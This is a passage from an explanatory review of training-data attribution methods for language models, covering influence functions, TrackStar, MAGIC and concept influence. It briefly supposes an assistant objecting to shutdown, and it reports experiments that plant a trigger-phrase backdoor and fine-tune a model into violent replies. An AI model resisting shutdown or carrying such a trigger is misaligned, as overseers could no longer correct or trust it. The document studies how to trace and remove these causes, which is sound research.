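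If the search does find a page that gives Graz, a score near zero may mean that the model does not apply what it learned from the page to the user's question, as with the reversed sentences. It could also mean that the model already predicts the page so well that the page's gradient is tiny. To tell these apart, the developer could score the same page against a question that closely follows its wording. If the page clearly influences the answer to that question but not to the user's, the problem is probably failed generalisation.

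Grosse and colleagues looked only for text that made a reply more likely. To explain an error, it would also be worth looking for text that makes the right answer less likely. The pages about the Viennese composer Korvath, for example, would have a negative influence on "Graz". A developer could also subtract each document's influence on "Graz" from its influence on "Vienna" to find text that favours the wrong answer over the right one.

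Any such ranking would need careful reading. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test using facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Only 19% of the top-ranked sentences named both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one.

If influence is spread over many documents and none resembles the answer, the model is less likely to have recited it. The model has probably generalised from its training text, though perhaps badly. The assistant that objected to shutdown may have learned from many stories how characters talk when they face death, and then talked that way about itself.

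## Tracing facts through a pre-training corpus

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of a training corpus, so they could easily have missed the one page about an obscure person. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire corpus. They pre-trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, the web corpus that Kandpal and colleagues had edited. That part contains 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they used a method called TrackStar to score every passage by its influence on the answer.

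### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar compares the gradient of a training passage with the gradient of the query, as other influence methods do. The difficulty is that each gradient has billions of numbers, far too many to store for every passage. TrackStar therefore compresses each gradient once and keeps the result for all later queries:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the passage. For the query, it uses only the loss on the answer, such as "USA" after "Carleton College is located in the following country:".
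2. It divides each number in the gradient by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, which the optimiser has already estimated during training. Otherwise a few parameters whose gradients are always large would dominate the comparison.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers, which reduces it to 65,536 numbers. Two gradients that line up well before this step will usually still line up afterwards.
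4. It applies an approximate Hessian, calculated from the compressed gradients of both the passages and the queries. This reduces the weight of whatever many queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
5. It scales every gradient to the same length.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two results:

score = cos(*G*(passage), *G*(query)), where *G*(*z*) = *R*^(−1/2) *P* (∇*L*(*z*) / √*V*)

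Here *V* is the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient, *P* is the random table and *R* is the approximate Hessian. Each side gets half of the Hessian correction, so together they apply the full inverse, as in the influence formula. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

The last step, scaling each gradient to unit length, matters most. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), a short relevant passage has the gradient (0.9, 0.1) and a long rambling one has (3, 10). Without scaling, the dot product with the query's gradient is 0.9 for the relevant passage and 3 for the rambling one. With scaling, the scores are 0.99 and 0.29. On C4, a version of TrackStar without the last two steps ranked a passage stating the fact in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts. Adding scaling raised this to 39.3%, and adding the Hessian as well raised it to 51.5%.

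Scaling also changes what the score means. Grosse and colleagues could read an influence of 0.1 as an estimated change in log-probability, but a TrackStar score only ranks passages. Passages rank higher if they would help with the answer being traced while changing little else in the model.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a Google model that searches by meaning. One of their two measures was how high each method ranked a passage that states the fact. If the first such passage comes third, the method scores 1/3 for that fact, and the average over all facts is the mean reciprocal rank. For C4, a language model judged which passages stated the fact. People checked a sample of its judgements and found about one in eight wrong.

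The other measure was the effect on the model. The researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The tail-patch score is the average of this increase over the top ten passages for each fact. The table gives results for searches of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and of C4.

| Method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability (points) | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability (points) |
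|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's passages also had more effect than sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

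The comparison of effects is biased towards TrackStar, however. A small training step on a passage changes an answer's log-probability roughly in proportion to how well the passage's gradient lines up with the answer's. TrackStar ranks passages by a very similar measure, whereas BM25 uses no gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that tail-patch scores agree closely with a measure based on retraining, which is somewhat reassuring. But the one method that did not fit the pattern also uses no gradients, comparing a model's internal representations of texts instead, so the agreement may not extend to BM25.

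The effect of a passage also depends on what the model has already learned. When the model had answered correctly, a sentence stating the fact raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.32 points, compared with 0.69 for the sentences TrackStar found. When the model had answered wrongly, the increases were 1.10 points for a sentence stating the fact and 1.42 for TrackStar's. So for errors, showing the model the fact worked nearly as well as showing it the sentences TrackStar found.

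Results from small searches can be misleading. TRAK, an older gradient method, had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it only had to pick the right sentences from about 300 candidates per fact. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

### Guesses based on a name

Many of the top passages suggest how a model could guess an answer it had not learned. For the birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest (Paris), the top passage is about a different Jean-Baptiste, who turned the film *2001* into animated GIFs. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage is a profile of another Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities when it has no information about the person. A model might produce "Vienna" for Ilse Korvath in this way.

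Some top passages seem to be noise. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit is an advert for a podcast about games and comics. It is hard to tell by reading alone whether such a passage is noise or a real but surprising influence.

The researchers also took 1,592 of the model's wrong answers and searched C4 for passages that had influenced them. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were not really mistakes. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the key had Australia, although both countries have a Victoria Park.

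Much more often, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer. That fits guessing better than recitation, but it leaves open whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it. The researchers chose only facts whose two names appear together in at least one C4 passage, but Kandpal and colleagues had found that only a third of such documents contain enough to answer the question. The natural next step would be to search for the right answer with BM25, which is better at finding passages that state a fact.

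### Why the source can rank low

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why gradient methods miss such passages. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. Some facts concerned made-up functions that always return the same output, and others were rules for sorting objects into queues.

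When the corpus had one document per function, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it recovered less than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and TrackStar stayed below 35% throughout. BM25 did well in every version because each function had a distinctive name. A search for "Korvath" would have the same advantage.

Yu and colleagues found two causes. A document may state the fact in just a few tokens, but the usual score averages over all of them. The gradient also almost disappears for tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right token a probability *p*, then

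gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* makes it one hundredth the size of the gradient on the right. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute very little to this gradient.

The researchers switched to a loss called the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of the simplest gradient method, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents recovered from 1% to 100%. Averaging only the top tokens alone gave 30%, and changing the loss alone gave 35%.

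This may also explain why the opening of *Anna Karenina* had such a low influence score in Grosse and colleagues' study. That score reasonably estimated the effect of training on one more copy. The new score is better at finding where a model learned something, but it doesn't estimate the effect of further ordinary training.

### A controlled test in pre-training

Sindlinger and colleagues brought a similar check to pre-training, where the model can learn from far more than a few planted documents. Their test has three steps:

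1. Remove every sentence with some property from the corpus, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Rank the full model's training sentences by influence on each of these items, and count how many of the top ten come from the removed text.

The models used GPT-2 architectures with up to 356 million parameters and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared TrackStar with K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, and with a method that uses no Hessian. They subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test item from its influence on the right version.

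K-FAC worked best for grammar. The table shows its results for the model trained on the most text. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Right and wrong versions | Accuracy with the text (%) | Accuracy without it (%) | Top-ten sentences from the removed text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 51 |
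| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 50 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |

The highest figure is for "there are", the pattern for which removing the text mattered least. Only 69 of its 1,000 test items met the conditions in step 2. The filter had missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a sample checked by hand, so the second model could still learn the pattern.

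BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". But BM25 matches words, and the researchers had found the sentences to remove by searching for those pronouns, so it was almost certain to score well. Many of the sentences counted as misses for K-FAC were also plausible influences. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

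Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences came from the removed text when the model had trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and at most 26% when it had trained on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, most of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact. About 22% of the top sentences had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. This scaling removes TrackStar's bias towards long passages but seems to create a bias towards short fragments.

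The figures for facts probably understate how well the methods work. A sentence counted as correct only if it named both entities, but for less common names the researchers had also removed sentences naming just one. Nadkarni and colleagues' deletions suggest that such sentences do help a model learn a fact, so the test may count some real causes as mistakes.

BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. Much of BM25's poor result comes from the subtraction. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels the shared words, so BM25 searches for little more than "France". When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 improved substantially.

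### When deleting one fact corrects another

Removing sentences that gave evidence for certain facts lowered overall accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The removal covered only facts that the full model knew and whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. A fact counted as known if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question.

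The small drops conceal much larger changes in both directions:

| Number of facts | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both models | 61 | 398 |
| Right only with the full corpus | 52 | 261 |
| Right only after the deletion | 30 | 158 |
| Wrong in both models | 458 | 2,404 |

On Wikipedia, the full model got 659 of the facts right, and the second model got 261 of those (40%) wrong. But the second model also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the deleted sentences hardly mattered.

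Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. Before the deletion, the model gave the wrong capital for the Czech Republic. Removing the evidence about Warsaw made Warsaw a less likely answer to every question about capitals, and Prague became the model's top answer. This could happen without the model learning anything new about Prague. Suppose the model originally gave Warsaw a log-probability of −3.0 and Prague −3.2. If Warsaw falls to −5.0 and Prague stays at −3.2, the answer becomes correct.

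An investigator who looked only at documents about the Czech Republic would miss the reason the model gives Warsaw as its capital. The corpus may mention Prague hundreds of times, so the data is not missing in the ordinary sense. Deleting text that says Warsaw is the capital of Poland corrects the answer. This looks like evidence of memorisation, but the model did not reproduce the deleted claim. It had learned a true fact and applied it to the wrong country, so failed generalisation is the closest of the three explanations.

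How often this happens is uncertain. In the test, a model ranks a fixed list of candidates, so lowering one competing candidate's score can easily change which candidate ranks first. The researchers also trained each model only once, with the text in a different order for each. Some of the 158 gains and some of the 261 losses may be chance differences between runs. Training a second model on the full corpus in another order would show how many answers change when no text is missing.

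Many facts also survived the deletion. The researchers did not delete every mention of names that appeared in 30,000 or more sentences, such as France, because that would have removed too much of the corpus. They may also have missed unusual spellings, and the second model could have guessed some answers.

### Checking indirect evidence by retraining

Dai and colleagues used influence scores to identify which sentences mattered, rather than deciding in advance as Sindlinger and colleagues did. They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on each of 15 grammatical patterns, then used hand-written rules to exclude direct examples of the pattern. They treated the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

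To test whether these sentences mattered, the researchers deleted them and retrained the model from the same starting point. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns, in all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

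The researchers chose what to delete using one set of test sentences and measured the damage using another, so the way they chose the deletions does not by itself explain the result. The damage was also largely confined to the targeted pattern. Deleting the evidence for one pattern typically lowered the score on that pattern by 11.4 points but on another by only 0.3. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 did less harm.

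One of the influential sentences is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It supported a pattern that the researchers tested with sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where a model might wrongly prefer "itself". The ESPN sentence has the same link between a plural subject and "themselves", but lacks the clause between subject and verb that makes the test sentence difficult. The indirect evidence generally shared more of a pattern's structure than random sentences did, but only slightly more of its vocabulary.

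These results make some of the apparent misses in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar test look more like successes. But Dai and colleagues tested 60,000 sentences at a time, and many of those could be irrelevant as long as enough were relevant. The experiment supports using influence scores to choose a large group of useful sentences, but it doesn't justify trusting the top-ranked sentence.

The largest drops in score were generally on patterns that the models had barely learned, where performance may depend on a few fragile cues. One exception was a pattern involving the word "only", on which the models scored 82%. Deleting the indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than deleting random sentences did. A model can therefore score well on a pattern while depending on a small part of the corpus.

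Dai and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on grammar because linguists have theories about which sentences should be related. When a method rates a passage as influential but the passage does not state the fact, researchers have no comparable theory for deciding whether the influence is real or noise.

### Judging attribution by its use

Researchers can also test a ranking by using it to choose training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves these choices.

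Matlin and colleagues point out that a ranking of documents applies only to the model that produced it. But if researchers can identify what the influential documents have in common, they can turn it into a rule for choosing text from other corpora. Matlin and colleagues propose a demanding test of such rules. A rule must work on a new corpus and outperform methods that need less computing, such as a classifier that rates the quality of text. Each method gets the same total amount of computing, including any used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules based on attribution cannot pass this test. They report no new experiments, so it remains unknown whether such rules would pass.

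They also argue that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A document's value depends on the state of the model, the rest of the training mix and how much training remains. For example, text that helped a model acquire an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and text that had little effect at first may become useful after the model has learned something else.

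Consistent with this argument, Chang and colleagues found that sentences stating a fact had about a third as much effect on a model that already answered correctly as on one that did not. The tail-patch score measures how much further training on a passage would help the finished model, so TrackStar's lead over BM25 on that score is weak evidence about which passages originally taught the model its answers.

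Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which removing highly ranked documents exposed a problem with the ranking. Coalson and colleagues had used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens. When the researchers instead discouraged the model from learning a selected 2% of tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a few tokens mattered much more than the rest of the documents.

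Usefulness is a good standard for a developer planning the next model, but a weaker one for someone trying to explain an error in the current model. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the data can succeed even if the reason for making it was wrong. A developer might add thousands of biographies of Austrian scientists and find that the next model correctly gives Korvath's birthplace as Graz. The new pages might have supplied the missing fact, made an existing one easier to recall, or weakened the model's tendency to give Vienna as the birthplace of Austrian scientists.

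## Predicting the effect of removing one training example

To explain an error, a developer needs to know how the model that made it would have turned out with different training data. An improvement in the next model can't settle this, because that model comes from a new training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tries to predict what one particular model would have done if certain examples had been missing from its training and nothing else had changed. In small-scale tests, its predictions came very close to the results of retraining.

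### Holding everything else fixed

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. A different order alone can change the result. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data. If 2 comes before 4, θ moves to 1 and then to 2.5. If 4 comes first, θ moves to 2 and stays there.

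No method can predict these differences from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of results between runs

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the same for every method. Most earlier methods therefore try to predict the average result of training on the changed data. This average describes a way of training models, but the model that gave the wrong answer may be far from the average.

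Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second part by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other random choice. When they leave out a document, the others keep their places. The effect of leaving it out then has a single value, apart from tiny differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic.

The prediction applies only to the training run for which it was calculated. If a model says that Ilse Korvath was born in Vienna, the method can predict whether that model would still say so if a certain page had been removed from its training data. Removing the same page might have had no effect if training had started from different parameters. A developer deciding whether to delete the page before training the next model would want the average effect across runs, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest estimating by repeating the calculation for several runs.

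### Taking the gradient through the whole run

MAGIC gives every training example a weight, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The model's output *f* depends on these weights through the whole of training. The predicted output after a change in the weights is

*f*(new weights) ≈ *f*(original weights) + sum over examples of (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ) × (change in *w*ᵢ)

The derivative ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ is the influence of example *i*. Grosse and colleagues estimated influence from the finished model with an approximate inverse Hessian. MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY that works backwards through training:

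1. It calculates how the output would respond to a small change in each of the finished model's parameters.
2. It goes back one training step, reloads the parameters and examples from that point, and calculates how a little extra weight on each example would have changed the output.
3. It calculates how the output would respond to a small change in the parameters before that step, and repeats the process for the step before.
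4. When it reaches the start of training, it adds up the contributions of each example.

In the example with 2 and then 4, the output is θ itself. The last step moved θ from 1 to 2.5, so the influence of the 4 is 1.5. The first step moved θ by 1, but moving halfway towards 4 halves any earlier difference in θ, so the influence of the 2 is 0.5.

| Removed | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 2 |
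| The 4 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 |

The formula correctly predicts the effect of removing either number alone, but not the effect of removing both. Once the 4 is gone, the effect of the 2 is no longer halved, so removing the 2 lowers θ by 1 instead of 0.5. The formula misses this interaction because it adds up effects calculated separately. In a real network, even a prediction for one example is approximate, because the output does not change linearly as the example's weight falls from 1 to 0.

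The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weights must not change the derivative wildly. Many standard ways of training are not smooth, and finding a version that is can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of anything the model learned in those steps.

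### Predictions against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data, predicting the model's loss on a test example, and retraining to find the actual loss. They repeated this with different random removals and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. This correlation, called the linear datamodelling score, is 1 if the predicted and actual losses are in the same order across the removals and about 0 if they are unrelated.

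MAGIC's average score was 0.96 on a small image-recognition network, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method tested. On an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The predictions of the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were so far off in scale that they had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph.

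MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, which is expected of a formula that adds separate effects. The comparison with earlier methods somewhat favours MAGIC, because those methods aim to predict average results and the test scored them on a single run. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Tracing one output takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the image network this took about 15 minutes on one chip, and the older methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But every further output needs its own pass through training, whereas the older methods need hardly any extra compute for more outputs. Tracing a single answer through all of a leading language model's training in this way could cost a billion dollars or more. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they are not evidence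 that the method works for pre-training.

### When one example disappears in the noise

The leave-one-out effect is the change that results from retraining a model without one example. A researcher who does not fix the random choices in training may need a huge number of runs to measure it. Suppose that removing a page lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01 on average, and that this log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 800 runs with the page and 800 without it, the measured difference would typically be only twice its standard error.

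Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that variation between training runs explains much of the poor match between influence estimates and retraining. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". A method may correctly predict a small shift in the average result, yet its predictions may barely correlate with the results of single runs. Bae and colleagues had already pointed out other ways in which retraining differs from the small adjustment that influence functions estimate.

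The noise also affects influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and swapped the positions of two examples of the digit 1 in the training order. One of them got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. An investigator with only one of the two runs could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about that example.

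### How the spread of results changes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating each training run as a draw from a range of possible models, and measuring how removing an example changes that range. Removal may change the average result or how spread out the results are, and each change can be measured separately. The Wasserstein distance reflects both, because it is how far one set of results would have to shift to match the other.

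A change in the spread between training runs can change how often a model makes an error, even if the average stays the same. Suppose a model's log-probability is on average 1 higher for "Graz" than for "Vienna", and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. If the differences follow a bell curve, almost every run answers "Graz". If removing a page leaves the average at 1 but raises the standard deviation to 1, about 16% of runs will answer "Vienna". A method that measures only the change in the average would give the page an influence of zero.

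Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example of this when they fitted curves to a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Two examples can also have the same average effect but differ in importance. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. A developer who will retrain once can be sure of a gain only by removing the first. A developer who will train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will gain the full point.

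Panda and colleagues therefore define an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could detect from the results of training whether the example was included. In general, this gives each example a curve showing the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Two examples' curves may cross, which leaves no clear ranking between them. They prove that when training consists of very many similar steps, the curve approaches a standard shape described by a single number, which can be used to rank examples. Real training has a limited number of steps and changes as it goes on, so the ranking is approximate.

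### Influence functions without a single best model

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached the influence formula without assuming that training finds a single best setting of the parameters. They followed how the effect of one example develops during training. Let *r* be the change in the final parameters for each unit of weight that one takes away from an example, *g* the gradient of the loss on that example, *H* the Hessian and η the size of the training steps. If every step uses all the data, then each step changes *r* as follows:

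new *r* = *r* − η(*Hr* − *g*)

Removing the example pushes the parameters away, while the curvature of the loss pulls them back. The two effects balance when *Hr* = *g*, so *r* settles at *H*⁻¹*g*, the inverse Hessian multiplied by the training gradient. The usual influence formula has the same product with the opposite sign, because it describes adding weight to the example instead of removing it.

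This argument applies wherever a training run settles, even if different runs end at different parameters. Shifting each model in a collection of trained models by its own *H*⁻¹*g*, divided by the number of training examples, gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced. An influence function therefore describes a change in the distribution of possible trained models, even though its formula uses only one model at a time.

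The proof requires conditions that language models may not meet. Training must continue until it settles at a minimum, with step sizes that shrink suitably, and the example must not push the parameters in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the results of the formula and the step-by-step calculation rose to about 90% late in training. The match may be worse for language models, which rarely reach a minimum.

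### Twenty documents when ten are enough

Even exact leave-one-out effects can fail to show that a group of documents is responsible for a model's correct answer. Suppose that 20 documents state Korvath's birthplace and a model needs at least 10 of them to answer correctly. Removing any one document leaves 19, so the answer does not change and every document's leave-one-out effect is zero. But removing 11 documents leaves 9, and the model gets the answer wrong.

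Adding up the scores doesn't help, because 11 scores of zero still add up to zero. MAGIC's formula also adds effects, so it would have the same problem. Its score of 0.97 wouldn't reveal this, because removing 1% of a corpus at random has practically no chance of removing 11 of these 20 documents together.

One solution is to measure each document's effect on a smaller corpus. If a researcher keeps each document with a probability of one half, there is an 18% chance that exactly 9 of the other 19 remain. In those cases the twentieth document determines the answer, so its average effect is 0.18 instead of zero. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when measuring counterfactual memorisation. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over subsets of every size and would give each document 1/20 of the credit. But such methods require training many models on different subsets,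 and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) says the Shapley approach takes too much computation to be practical even for small models.

Another solution is to measure something that changes before the answer does. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal the number of documents minus 9.5. The model answers correctly whenever the log-odds are positive.

| Documents left | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
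|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 99.997% |
| 19 | 9.5 | 99.993% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 9 | −0.5 | 38% |

Removing one document barely affects the probability. Multiplying that effect by 11 predicts a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the actual drop is 62 points. Each removal lowers the log-odds by exactly 1, so adding up the effects on the log-odds correctly predicts the error. A real model is unlikely to follow such a neat rule. Its log-odds may also stop rising once there are enough documents, in which case removing one would barely change them either.

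A simpler approach is to remove every document that states the fact, although any indirect evidence would remain.

### Three choices behind every influence score

The estimated influence of a training example may depend on what one measures, because different measures answer different questions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three choices behind every influence score. The first is which behaviour of the model to measure, such as its loss or the score it gives to an answer. The second is the intervention on the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight. The third is the training process that turns the changed data into a new model, which can range from one extra step to complete retraining.

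Two methods that make different choices can both be accurate and still rank the examples differently. To show this, Li and colleagues used a simple model that classifies pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate the effects without the approximations that a large network needs. They also ran the comparisons on a small neural network for image recognition. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of examples that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders.

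| Choice | Versions compared | Simple model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss; lead over the strongest wrong answer | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss; raw score of the right answer | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal; large extra weight | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One extra step; five extra steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training process | One extra step; adjustment to a new minimum | 0.04 | 0.06 |

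A τ of 0.04 means that the two rankings agree on 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They differ because one is based on the effect of a single training step and the other on a new minimum, not because of a bad approximation.

The figure of 0.06 for removal in the neural network needs more caution. Removing an example should have the opposite effect to adding weight to it, but about 90% of the time both interventions changed the output in the same direction. A likely reason is that the network had not reached a minimum, so the further training in both cases had the same effect on the output whichever example was involved.

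Li and colleagues prove that two measures give the same exact ranking of single examples if one always rises when the other does, as log-odds does with probability. In the example with 20 documents, switching to log-odds would keep the documents in the same order but make their effects add up to the right total.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. They had given 500 of these a wrong answer, such as that a car key is two feet long. Another 500 had the right answer but an explanation taken from another question. For example, a question asking which word is the odd one out came with the explanation that water is wet. They then used four attribution methods to look for each kind of corrupted example.

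The methods found the wrong answers well when they measured the model's score for the answer or its lead over the other options. The area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. It was only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. For the mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. One method scored 0.60 using that loss and 0.24 using the right answer's lead.

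In another test, the researchers taught the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, which it did 81% of the time. They removed the 10% of examples that the best combination of method and measure ranked highest, and retrained the model. The rate fell to 5%, about the same as when they removed all the harmful examples directly. So a good choice of measure can identify examples that cause a behaviour, although here the researchers knew what the behaviour was and had planted its cause.

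### Tracing a concept instead of a reply

An investigator may care more about the tendency behind a reply than about its exact words. Kowal and colleagues developed Concept Influence, which replaces the log-probability of the reply with a measure of how strongly a concept is active inside the model. The measure is the dot product *v* · *a*, where *a* is the model's hidden state at some layer and *v* is a direction that researchers have linked to the concept. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

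The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset in which half the examples expressed extreme or harmful opinions. When asked how it would get revenge on someone, the model recommended attacking the person with a weapon bought on the black market. The reply also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers sorted the training text by topic, using features that another model had learned, to see what kind of text had influenced the reply.

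Ordinary influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. When the target was a direction for "evil", the top topics included slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Most of these topics' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

Kowal and colleagues see the first list as a sign that ordinary influence functions give too much weight to superficial wording. But the reply contained legal language, so text about legal terms may really have made those words more likely. The second list instead shows what strengthened a trait the researchers had chosen in advance. This is useful when they already suspect the trait, but it could hide an unexpected cause.

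On four datasets that each mixed ordinary and harmful examples, retraining without the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait more than retraining without those that ordinary influence functions chose. The two methods took about the same time. A much simpler filter, which only measures how well an example's hidden state lines up with *v*, was 20 times faster. It often worked nearly as well, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples looked unlike the behaviour, as with mistakes in maths problems.

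A developer asking why a model wrongly gives "Vienna" as someone's birthplace should probably measure how strongly the model prefers that word to "Graz", rather than measure a general concept. Measuring the concept might help if the developer wants to know why the model invents birthplaces at all.

### Errors along the training path

Some methods that need less compute also follow training step by step but approximate what happened at each one. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated why these methods go wrong in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They compared the methods' predictions with what happened when they removed an example from one training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged.

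The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Most language models train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's step. Removing an example therefore changes these averages as well as the parameters. When Deng and colleagues accounted for this, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test with GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 in one with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

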